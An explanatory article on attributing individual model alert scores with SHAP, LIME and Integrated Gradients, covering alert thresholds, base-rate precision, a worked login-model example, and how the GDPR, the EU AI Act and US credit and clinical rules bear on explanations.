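# Explaining Model Alerts Before Acting on Them: SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients

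## Alerts, actions and explanations of single scores

Organisations use statistical and machine-learning models to monitor events that are too numerous for people to check individually, such as logins, card payments, server readings and patients' vital signs. For each event, the model takes a set of inputs, called features, and returns a score, a number that is higher the more suspicious or risky the event looks. An alert is an event that the model flags for attention or action because its score reaches a threshold set by the organisation. The analyst is the person who decides whether the alert is real, such as a fraud investigator in a bank or a nurse in a hospital.

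A score of 0.93 alone gives an analyst nothing to check. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and Integrated Gradients each add an attribution, which is a list of numbers, one per feature, that divides the model's score among the features. An attribution is one kind of per-alert explanation, or explanation of a single score. A description of the whole model would instead cover which features matter across all cases. Many people hold that an organisation should have a per-alert explanation before it lets a model act.

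### From score to alert

Teams often set the alert threshold according to how many alerts they can review. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores each login to a company's online services against the user's own previous two weeks and against colleagues in similar roles. If the team can review k alerts a day and the model scores N logins a day, the paper sets the threshold at the score that only the top k/N of recent logins exceeded. A team with time for 200 alerts among a million logins thus sees the most unusual 0.02%, however many attacks occurred that day. Scores above a second, higher threshold can trigger automatic action, but only action that does not restrict anyone's access. That caution seems wise, because on staged attacks in login records from Los Alamos, the detector ranked events slightly worse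 than two simpler methods did (0.73 against 0.76, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Fraud teams commonly want three outcomes from one score. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), the bank approves a payment that scores at or below a lower threshold, blocks one at or above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to a reviewer. Thresholds can also change during the day. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, includes a policy that raises the alert threshold as the review queue lengthens, so a payment that would raise an alert on a quiet night may pass without one in a busy hour. Khaleghpour and McKinney (2026) point out in *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* that a higher threshold spares reviewers some false alerts but lets more illicit transactions through.

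IT operations involve more steps between score and action. *AI for IT Operations (AIOps) on Cloud Platforms* (Cheng, Sahoo and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into four stages: observe, detect, engage and act. A detector picks up response times outside their usual range. Engineers then locate the fault before anyone reboots a server, adds capacity or returns to an earlier version of the software.

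Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Version 2 gives every emergency and hospitalised patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had tuned version 2 on its own past patients. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a score of 20 would have raised an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

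### What follows an alert

An organisation can attach very different consequences to the same alert. The mildest is ranking, which moves the case up a list that someone was already going to read. A notification interrupts a person, such as a clinician who receives a sepsis alert. A recommendation names a specific step for a person to take. The most serious consequence is automatic action by the system, which may be reversible, such as ending a session or holding a payment, or irreversible, such as wiping a disk.

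Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, sort IT systems by authority on a similar five-level scale, whose top level is limited to reversible actions that people have approved in advance. Most of the 22 systems built on language models that they audited were well below that level. Fourteen only gave advice, six could run their own searches but not change anything, and two could make changes.

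Classifying actions as reversible or irreversible takes some care. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), which describes an automated security system, counts isolating an email or cutting a live session as reversible, and wiping data or destroying a credential as irreversible. Only a person may authorise the irreversible actions. *SecODD* (2026), a governance scheme for automated cyber defence, instead assigns actions to its upper tier by their legal and business consequences. That tier includes both credential revocation and data quarantine, although someone can usually release quarantined data. Approving an action does not change whether it is reversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, fixed by what the tool does and what undoing it takes in practice. By that test a blocked login is reversible because a technician can lift the block, although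 a doctor locked out of the records for an hour has still lost that time.

Automatic action is already routine for some alerts. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the security team of a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the centre's network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts, and a router handled 44.9% of them without human involvement, for instance by blocking the address behind the alert. The team had limited the router to patterns in which the team had high confidence, but by the researchers' count, roughly two in five of the alerts it handled came from legitimate activity.

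### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Precision is the share of alerts that are real. When the event is rare, precision can be low even for a very good model. If 100 of 1,000,000 logins are hostile, a model that detects 99% of the hostile ones and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others will produce 99 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, a precision of about 9%.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
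|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile logins | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Legitimate logins | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The analyst receives about 1,100 alerts and 99 of them are real, so precision is about 9%. The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Write p for the share of events that are hostile, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Because p is tiny, precision depends far more on the false-alarm rate f than on the detection rate d. Raising d from 99% to 100% lifts precision only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting f tenfold, to 0.01%, lifts it to about 50%.

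*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument with harsher numbers. Its example is a small site that writes 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected a security officer who met mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them, though the evidence came from power stations and mills because nobody had yet tested this on intrusion alarms. Later accounts are consistent with that expectation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes analysts who cope with too many weak alerts by suppressing whole categories or skimming by severity, which creates blind spots for attackers to exploit.

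Alert logs from working systems agree with this arithmetic, but the share of alerts that are real depends on how "real" is defined. At the supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues could tie only 1,114 of the 14.4 million alerts, about 0.01%, to successful attacks. Another 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers, where the detection rule fired correctly on behaviour that had a legitimate reason. They could not determine the cause of the rest. Precision is therefore about 0.01% if only successful attacks count, and at least 27% if failed attacks count too. The higher figure seems right for deciding whether to block an address, and the lower one for deciding whether to open a full investigation.

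The sepsis model's precision also depends on whether we count hospital visits or individual scores. Sepsis is not especially rare in hospital; Wong and colleagues found it in 2% to 7% of visits, depending on the site. Precision was 13% to 26% when each visit was counted once, but 2% to 4% when each score was counted separately and an alert was right only if sepsis followed within four hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports similar figures for the same model: 14.5% by hospital stay and about 4% by score, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. A vendor could honestly quote either figure, but the one by score describes what a nurse who answers every alert will experience.

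Low precision matters more for some actions than for others. At 9% precision, an analyst who checks eleven alerts finds about one attacker, which may be worth the time. Automatically blocking the users behind the same alerts would lock out about ten legitimate users for every attacker stopped.

### The login model

A small invented model makes the idea of an attribution concrete. The login model scores a login from two inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1: a is the rate of failed logins on the account, and b is how unusual the country is for that user. The formula is

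score = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.1b + 0.6a²b

and the company automatically blocks any login that scores 0.8 or more. There is also a third input, c, which holds the same failed-login rate as a but comes from a second log. In real traffic a and c always agree. The model ignores c, which appears nowhere in the formula.

The alert to be explained has a = b = c = 1 and scores 1.0. Switching a and b on and off gives four scores, whatever the value of c:

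| Failed logins (a) | Unusual country (b) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | allowed |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | allowed |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | allowed |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | blocked |

Neither input alone can cause a block. Even for a login from the most unusual country possible, the failed-login rate has to reach about 0.85 before the score crosses the threshold.

Dividing the score requires a reference input, called the baseline, to compare the alert with. A natural choice here is a login with all three inputs at 0, which scores 0.1. The attribution then divides the remaining 0.9 among the inputs. Of this, a alone adds 0.2 and b alone adds 0.1. The other 0.6 appears only when both are present, and the formula does not determine how to split it between them. We would expect c to get nothing, since changing it never changes the score.

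SHAP and LIME can explain any model, because they only need to give it inputs and read its scores. Integrated Gradients can explain only differentiable models, whose scores change smoothly with the inputs. It works on the login model and most neural networks, but not on models built from decision trees, such as the sepsis model.

### The score, the alert and the cause

An attribution might credit the whole 0.9 to failed logins and the unusual country, and describe the model accurately, even though the login is harmless. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy, either of which can be present without the other. Decision accuracy is whether the system's judgement was correct. Explanation accuracy is whether the explanation correctly reflects how the system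 reached that judgement.

An employee on holiday whose phone keeps retrying an old password and an intruder abroad who is guessing passwords can both produce a = b = c = 1. The model gives both logins a score of 1.0, and an attribution computed from the model and those inputs can't systematically distinguish them. Such cases are ordinary. At the supercomputing centre, researchers with valid accounts log in from other countries, and Ghantasala and colleagues list misconfiguration among their threat categories because a badly set-up automated service can repeatedly fail to log in with no attacker involved.

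To find out whether the alert is real, the analyst needs evidence that the model did not have, such as a call to the employee, a travel booking or a record of what the account did next. An attribution can help with the search. For example, if the country accounts for much of the score, the travel booking is a good place to start. An attribution can also give the analyst reason to doubt the alert by showing that most of the score comes from a faulty feature, but only if the analyst already knows that the feature is faulty that week.

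Explaining an alert's score does not necessarily identify what caused the event, and the clearest examples come from IT operations. Zhao and colleagues describe a payment service whose new release keeps objects in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills up, the software stalls while it clears space, payment calls slow down, the checkout page retries them, and the extra traffic pushes response times past the agreed limit, which triggers the alert. An attribution for this alert would probably point to slow calls and retry traffic, since those are the readings this kind of detector receives. Zhao and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain that an operator could have acted on, which here is the release. Restarting the slow process may bring response times down for a while, but the fault remains until someone rolls back the release.

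## The case for requiring an explanation before acting

The argument for explaining each alert before acting on it has four premises:

1. A model can give a high score for a bad reason.
2. An attribution shows the reason.
3. A person who sees a bad reason can recognise the error.
4. Recognising the error before anyone acts prevents the harm.

If all four hold, an organisation that acts on unexplained alerts accepts harm that it could have avoided.

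There is good evidence for premise 1. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) examines a detector of malicious Android apps. The detector was trained on harmless apps mostly from Google's store and malicious apps mostly from elsewhere. One of the five features that counted most towards "harmless" was the web address play.google.com, so the detector had learned, in part, to tell which store an app came from. A harmless app from another store could therefore look suspicious for a reason unrelated to its behaviour.

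A model can also lower a score for a bad reason. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models trained on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in those records, because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A hospital that used such a model to choose whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home.

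These two cases support premise 1, but they give less support to the rest of the argument. The researchers found both errors by examining what a whole model had learned, before anyone used it. Requiring an explanation for every alert can catch false alarms, but it can't catch cases the model misses. In the asthma case, the error made the score too low, so there would have been no alert to explain.

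Premises 2 and 3 are easier to doubt. Different methods can give different attributions for the same alert, and a person shown a correct attribution may still approve a wrong alert. Premise 4 seems right if the first three hold and the action can wait.

### Who makes the argument

In security research, the argument usually appears as a design principle. Tolay (2026), in *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation*, proposes a gateway that watches the traffic of connected devices such as cameras and thermostats and can slow, block or quarantine them. In this design, the model's output is a "risk signal" used as input to a separate policy, and each suspicious event comes with an explanation. Administrators would use the explanations to sort alerts, investigate false alarms, decide what to undo and revise the policy. The explanations should also be in words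 an administrator can use. "This camera sent connection requests to an unusual number of destinations" is more useful than a large weight beside the name of a feature. The paper gives reasons to expect a benefit, but it is a conceptual design and reports no measurements.

In IT operations, the complaint is that engineers will not adopt what they can't understand. Remil (2021), in *How Can Subgroup Discovery Help AIOps?*, reports that the best models for handling incidents are opaque, which strongly limits their use. Remil worked on the problem at Infologic, a French software company, with a model that was trained on 170,000 incidents and assigns each new one to a maintenance team. But Remil rejects explaining every prediction to a person, because there are too many each day for anyone to read. Remil instead proposes sorting predictions into a limited number of groups and giving each group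 one explanation that holds for all its members.

Some practitioners who sell security products also make this case. Richter (2026), in *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, argues that AI should repair software flaws by itself only if its work is transparent and verified. Richter co-founded Mondoo, which sells software for managing such flaws, though that commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong. Verification is a separate demand from explanation, because an engineer can verify a repair by running tests on it without knowing why the system chose it.

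The volume of alerts counts against requiring an explanation before every action. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells software that investigates alerts automatically. According to the survey, security teams never investigate or validate 55% of their alerts, and only 2% of organisations fully investigate every one. Dropzone has an obvious reason to publicise that backlog, but if the figure is even roughly right, requiring a person to read an explanation before any action would leave many alerts with no action at all.

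### When nobody reads the explanation first

The main difficulty with the argument is that when an action is automatic, nobody sees the explanation before it happens. Premise 3 requires a person who sees the explanation, and premise 4 requires that person to see it before the action. If the login model blocks an account in a fraction of a second and stores an attribution with the block, the attribution has not protected the user. An organisation could delay the block until an analyst has read the attribution, but then the action would no longer be automatic.

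Even when an action is automatic, an explanation can feed an automatic check beforehand or help people with review, rollback (undoing the action), appeal or debugging afterwards. What the explanation must provide depends on how it will be used.

| Use | Who or what uses the explanation | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Software, just before the action | Speed, numbers that hold steady on a rerun, and a tested rule for when to stop |
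| Later review | An auditor or analyst, days or weeks later | A stored record of the inputs, model version, baseline and threshold |
| Rollback | An operator, as soon as a fault comes to light | A list of the actions that depended on the fault |
| Appeal | The person affected | Plain words, the personal data used, and what would have changed the result |
| Debugging | An engineer | Patterns across many cases, including missed ones |

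The automatic check is the only one of these that can prevent a wrong action. Suppose the service that looks up a login's country breaks, and every login appears to come from the most unusual country possible. The company could add a rule that sends an alert to an analyst if the country accounts for more than a third of the rise in score, but it is more direct to have software rescore the login with the country input set to 0. For the alert in which every input is 1, the score falls from 1.0 to 0.3, below the blocking threshold of 0.8. Rescoring shows whether the block would stand without the faulty input, so an attribution adds little once the company knows which input to suspect.

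Later review depends most on the quality of the record. If the company retrains the login model in March and an auditor recomputes a January attribution with the new version, the result describes a model that did not make the decision. The company has to either keep the old model or compute and store the attribution when the decision is made. Tolay's design writes structured logs for this kind of review. Tolay also notes that explanations take time and computing power, so a gateway must select which events to explain.

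Rollback does not always require an explanation. Tolay makes blocks time-limited, so a wrong one ends even if nobody investigates it. An explanation helps when an operator has to choose which blocks to lift. If the country service was down from nine until noon, the company could restore every account blocked in those hours, or only those the model would not have blocked without the country input. The second option requires rescoring each case.

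Someone appealing a block can supply facts that the model lacked. The employee on holiday can say "I was in Portugal, and my phone had my old password", but only after learning that the country and the failed logins led to the block. The size of each contribution is of little use to that employee. An engineer needs to see patterns across many blocks. One odd attribution may be chance, but a thousand blocks that all rely on the country input suggest a fault worth fixing. Remil's grouped explanations suit that work better than separate ones.

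### London's objection

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, rejects the demand for explanation, at least in medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they work. Trials had shown that aspirin and lithium worked, but doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it helps.

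London adds that explanations in medicine are often wrong. Knowledge of disease is incomplete, and a treatment that makes sense in theory can turn out to be useless or harmful when tested. So where a less explainable model is more accurate, a general rule that favours explanation could harm patients. London argues that regulators should limit each system to the specific tasks on which it has been shown to be accurate and reliable, rather than trust any opaque model that does well on a benchmark.

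Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that on tables of meaningful features, models simple enough to read often predict about as well as opaque ones. If that holds for a given alert, the organisation can use a model that people can inspect without giving up much accuracy. Her argument does not support adding SHAP, LIME or Integrated Gradients to an opaque model, though. She would replace the model, because explanations added afterwards can misdescribe it.

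Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2022) reply on different grounds in *Machine learning in medicine: should the pursuit of enhanced interpretability be abandoned?* They doubt the comparison with drugs, because a model that recommends a treatment may take over part of the doctor's judgement, which a drug does not do. Existing negligence law depends on how a clinician reached a decision, so it is hard to apply when the clinician followed a recommendation that nobody can explain. They also argue that explainable models make bias easier to find, since good average accuracy can hide poor accuracy for a small group of patients. This is correct, but measuring accuracy separately for each group reveals the problem more directly.

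Applied to alerts, London's position has a weakness that has little to do with explanation, because it relies on validation that can be hard to get and can quickly go out of date. Attackers change their methods once a detector starts to block them, whereas the chemistry of aspirin stays the same however often doctors prescribe it. Many security teams also lack reliable outcomes to validate against. At the Illinois supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues could not determine the cause of about a quarter of the alerts. Even in hospitals, where outcomes are better recorded, each site had to tune the sepsis model to its own patients.

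These points limit what London's objection can justify. Evidence that a model is accurate at one site, at one threshold and for one kind of attack supports automatic action under those conditions, but gives much weaker support elsewhere. The points still do not support the four premises, because an attribution does not provide the missing outcomes either.

### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains the best-known right to an explanation. Article 22 restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give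 their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. A mobile operator had turned a customer away because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but an Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the score had come about. An expert then proposed that the company disclose her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

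The CJEU took a different view from the expert. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the ruling as saying that the person can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough, because most people could not follow it. The CJEU suggested it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

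That suggestion matters because an attribution divides the score among the inputs rather than showing what would happen if an input changed. For the login alert, setting the failed-login rate to 0 lowers the score by 0.8, and setting the country to 0 lowers it by 0.7. Those effects add up to 1.5, but the attributions must add up to 0.9, so they cannot also show what removing each input would do. The explanation the CJEU has in mind would be closer to this: "We blocked you because of repeated failed logins from an unusual country. With the same country, a failed-login rate below about 0.85 would not have led to a block." An attribution could help someone draft that message, but would probably not satisfy the ruling on its own.

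The right to an explanation applies only to decisions about a person that are made without meaningful human involvement and have a serious effect. It does not cover an alert about an overheating server, because that alert is not about a person. Even where the right applies, it does not require an explanation before the action, since the person asks for one afterwards.

Placing a person in the process doesn't always exempt an organisation from the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the GDPR to fraud alerts that had led Uber to deactivate drivers' accounts. It found that the human role in some of those decisions was little more than symbolic. A bank whose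 reviewers approve every block that a model recommends risks the same finding.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough), interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The article mentions "interpretation tools", and an attribution could be one. But it does not require an explanation of every output, and providing an attribution without the power to override the output or stop the system would not comply.

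Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it together with most other duties for high-risk systems. Those duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right covers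 decisions that a person makes with the help of a model. An attribution might supply some of the main elements, but it would not show what the threshold was, who reviewed the alert or how the score led to the decision.

The right in Article 86 is formally in force. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it follows the Act's general date of application. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives that date as 2 August 2026.

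In practice, Article 86 may cover very little for now. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. Under Article 111(2), as amended, the Act also applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed dates only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, that exempts most organisations that use such systems today, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, and AlgoSoc argues that it therefore remains secondary to the GDPR. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, is more hopeful. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it insists that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

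Many alerts fall outside the high-risk category. Annex III lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. It also lists safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, but the Act's recitals exclude components that serve only cybersecurity. Article 86 excludes all critical infrastructure systems.

The Omnibus further narrows the Act's coverage of machine alerts. A system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A system that serves solely to improve performance or efficiency does not qualify. An alert that a pump will soon need a service would usually fall outside this definition, while an alert that shuts down a boiler before it bursts would meet it. For factory machines, Article 14 does not apply directly even to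 the second kind of alert. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's direct regime and that the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

### Credit refusals and clinical software in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act sets a stricter standard for a narrower group of decisions. A lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant, normally within 30 days, and give the specific principal reasons either in the notice or on request. These must be the reasons the lender actually used, and saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

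This is the closest of the legal requirements here to a requirement for attribution. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, describes how a lender may choose the reasons it gives for a refusal. Acceptable methods include finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of applicants who just passed or of all applicants. Both methods compare each factor with a baseline and report the largest shortfalls, so the choice of baseline can change the reasons given for the same refusal.

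A lender can easily calculate the reasons for a decision made with a simple scorecard that adds up points. With a more complex model, it needs an attribution method such as SHAP. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator of consumer lending, warned that explanations added to a model afterwards only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. A lender can therefore base a lawful notice on an attribution once it has checked the attribution and turned it into specific reasons.

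The requirement does not apply to most fraud alerts. Regulation B generally does not count a declined card payment in a shop as an adverse action. But if the bank closes the customer's credit card account because of the same alert, it generally must give the customer reasons.

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept this test when it revised its guidance in January 2026. The FDA looks for a plain-language account of the inputs, the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation, along with relevant facts about the individual patient, such as missing data. An attribution provides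 only a small part of this information.

This condition concerns what a clinician can see before acting, but it is not a duty to explain. In effect, the law lets a company either sell software whose reasoning clinicians can check or sell it as a medical device, under the rules on safety and effectiveness. The second option is close to what London recommends. Emergency alarms have to be regulated as devices, because the FDA does not expect a clinician to have time for an independent review when a patient may be developing sepsis.

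### Ordinary alerts under these rules

Six typical alerts show how much these rules leave out.

| Alert and consequence | GDPR right to an explanation | AI Act | US credit or clinical rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow server, automatic restart | No | Usually no | No |
| Failing factory machine, automatic stop | No | Through machinery law, if the system has a safety function | No |
| Unusual employee login, account blocked for an hour | Probably not | Only if the employer uses the system to monitor staff | No |
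| Suspicious card payment, declined automatically | Possibly, if the effect is serious | No, because of the fraud exception | Usually no |
| Weak credit application, refused automatically | Yes | Articles 14 and 86, subject to the dates above | Yes, specific reasons |
| Possible sepsis, clinician notified | Usually no, because a clinician decides | Article 14 from August 2028, if a regulated device | Device regulation |

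Most security and machine-failure alerts therefore seem to fall outside the law on explanation, as suspected. The exceptions depend more on the consequence and the system's purpose than on the model. Losing access to email for an hour is probably not a "similarly significant" effect under the GDPR. A permanent block that costs a driver their income can be, as the Uber case shows, even if it results from the same kind of fraud score. The login model could also come under Annex III if an employer used it to monitor and evaluate how staff behave, which the Annex lists as an employment use.

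Even for the alerts they cover, the rules rarely require anyone to read an explanation before the system acts. Under the GDPR and Article 86, the affected person asks for an explanation afterwards, and a US lender can send its reasons after the refusal. The AI Act has one clear rule that a person must check first, which applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. From December 2027, an organisation may not act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for police and border work. They must confirm that the match is right, but the system does not have to explain how it found it.

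## Computing SHAP values for an alert

An attribution for the login alert has to divide 0.9 among failed logins (a), the unusual country (b) and the second log (c). This is difficult because 0.6 of the total appears only when a and b are both high. SHAP divides the 0.9 using Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a group's earnings among members who contribute different amounts.

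Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied the rule to single predictions in 2010, treating the features as the members of the group and the change in the model's score as the earnings. Lundberg and Lee introduced the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a score as a starting value plus one number per feature. They also proved that, for any given way of representing an absent feature, Shapley values are the only such numbers that satisfy three properties they considered desirable.

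### The Shapley formula

Start from the baseline, switch the features to their alert values one at a time, and note how much the score changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order. Leaving c aside for now, the login alert has two possible orders:

| Order | Change from a | Change from b |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
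| b, then a | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The second log never changes the score, so c gets 0. The starting value and the three attributions add up to the alert's score: 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.0.

The general formula gives the same averages without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, including the empty set. The other terms are:

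- φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, and d is the number of features.
- v(S) is the value function, which gives the model's output when only the features in S are known.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in that output when feature i joins the features in S.
- |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! is the weight of that change, where |S| is the number of features in S and an exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). It equals the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

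With all three login inputs, d is 3, and a can be added to four sets of the other inputs. Adding it raises the model's output by 0.2 for the empty set (weight 1/3) and {c} (weight 1/6), and by 0.8 for {b} (weight 1/6) and {b, c} (weight 1/3). The weighted sum is again 0.5.

In this calculation, each feature has either its alert value or its baseline value. The square in the model's a²b term therefore makes no difference, since a² equals a when a is 0 or 1.

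### Why the joint effect is split equally

Shapley values have three properties that matter for reading an attribution:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the alert's score minus the starting value, which is 0.9 here.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set of other features get equal values.
- Dummy: a feature that never makes a difference gets 0.

Under the fourth property, linearity, if a model is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs. Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the total has all four properties. Sarpong and Commey (2026) outline the proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and it is short enough to follow on the login model. Linearity lets us divide each part of the rise separately. By the dummy property, the 0.2 that requires only a goes to a, and the 0.1 that requires only b goes to b. The remaining 0.6 requires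 both inputs, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 0.3. The totals are 0.5 for a and 0.4 for b.

The equal split is a convention, though many people seem to find it natural. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed 34 people a small decision tree in which fever and cough together raised a disease risk score from 20 to 80. When asked to divide the 60 points, participants most often gave 30 to each. This mildly supports the rule, but it doesn't help an analyst who has reason to think failed logins are the better sign of an attack.

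Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from a different set of properties. The most useful is consistency, which requires that a feature's value not fall when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features. Some simpler methods violate this, including an older attribution method for trees that considers features only in the order the tree splits on them. In an example from Lundberg and colleagues, a new version of the disease model relies more on cough, but the older method gives cough less credit than before.

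### What an absent feature means

All of these guarantees depend on v(S), but the formula doesn't specify how to compute it. Most models need a number for every input, so someone has to choose values for the features that are supposed to be unknown. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that different choices give very different attributions, each of which is a Shapley value. The uniqueness proof therefore doesn't determine which attribution a company should use.

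The simplest option is a fixed baseline, where the software copies the known features from the alert and takes the rest from one reference input. This needs no estimation, but the reference can be arbitrary, even when it is all zeros. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a linear model in which a person's sex is coded as 0 or 1. For the same man and the same prediction, being male gets a value of 0 if male is coded as 0, but −10 if male is coded as 1.

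The marginal approach replaces the single reference with a set of background rows, such as 100 past logins. For each subset S, the software fills in the absent features from every background row and averages the scores. This gives the same result as computing fixed-baseline values against each row and averaging them. Because the method doesn't account for links between known and absent features, it can create inputs that never occur. For example, it may combine the alert's a = 1 with c = 0 from an ordinary login, although the two logs always agree in real traffic. This doesn't affect the login model's scores, because that model doesn't use c, but another model might give a meaningless score to an impossible login.

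The conditional approach avoids impossible inputs by filling in absent features only with values that occur with the known ones. If c is known to be 1, the software also sets a to 1. However, an input the model ignores can now receive credit. Suppose that failed logins and unusual countries are very rare and unrelated. Knowing only c then raises the expected score from about 0.1 to about 0.3, exactly as knowing a does. The conditional SHAP values are about 0.2 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.2 for c. The log the model ignores gets as much credit as the one it uses, and the country becomes the largest contributor.

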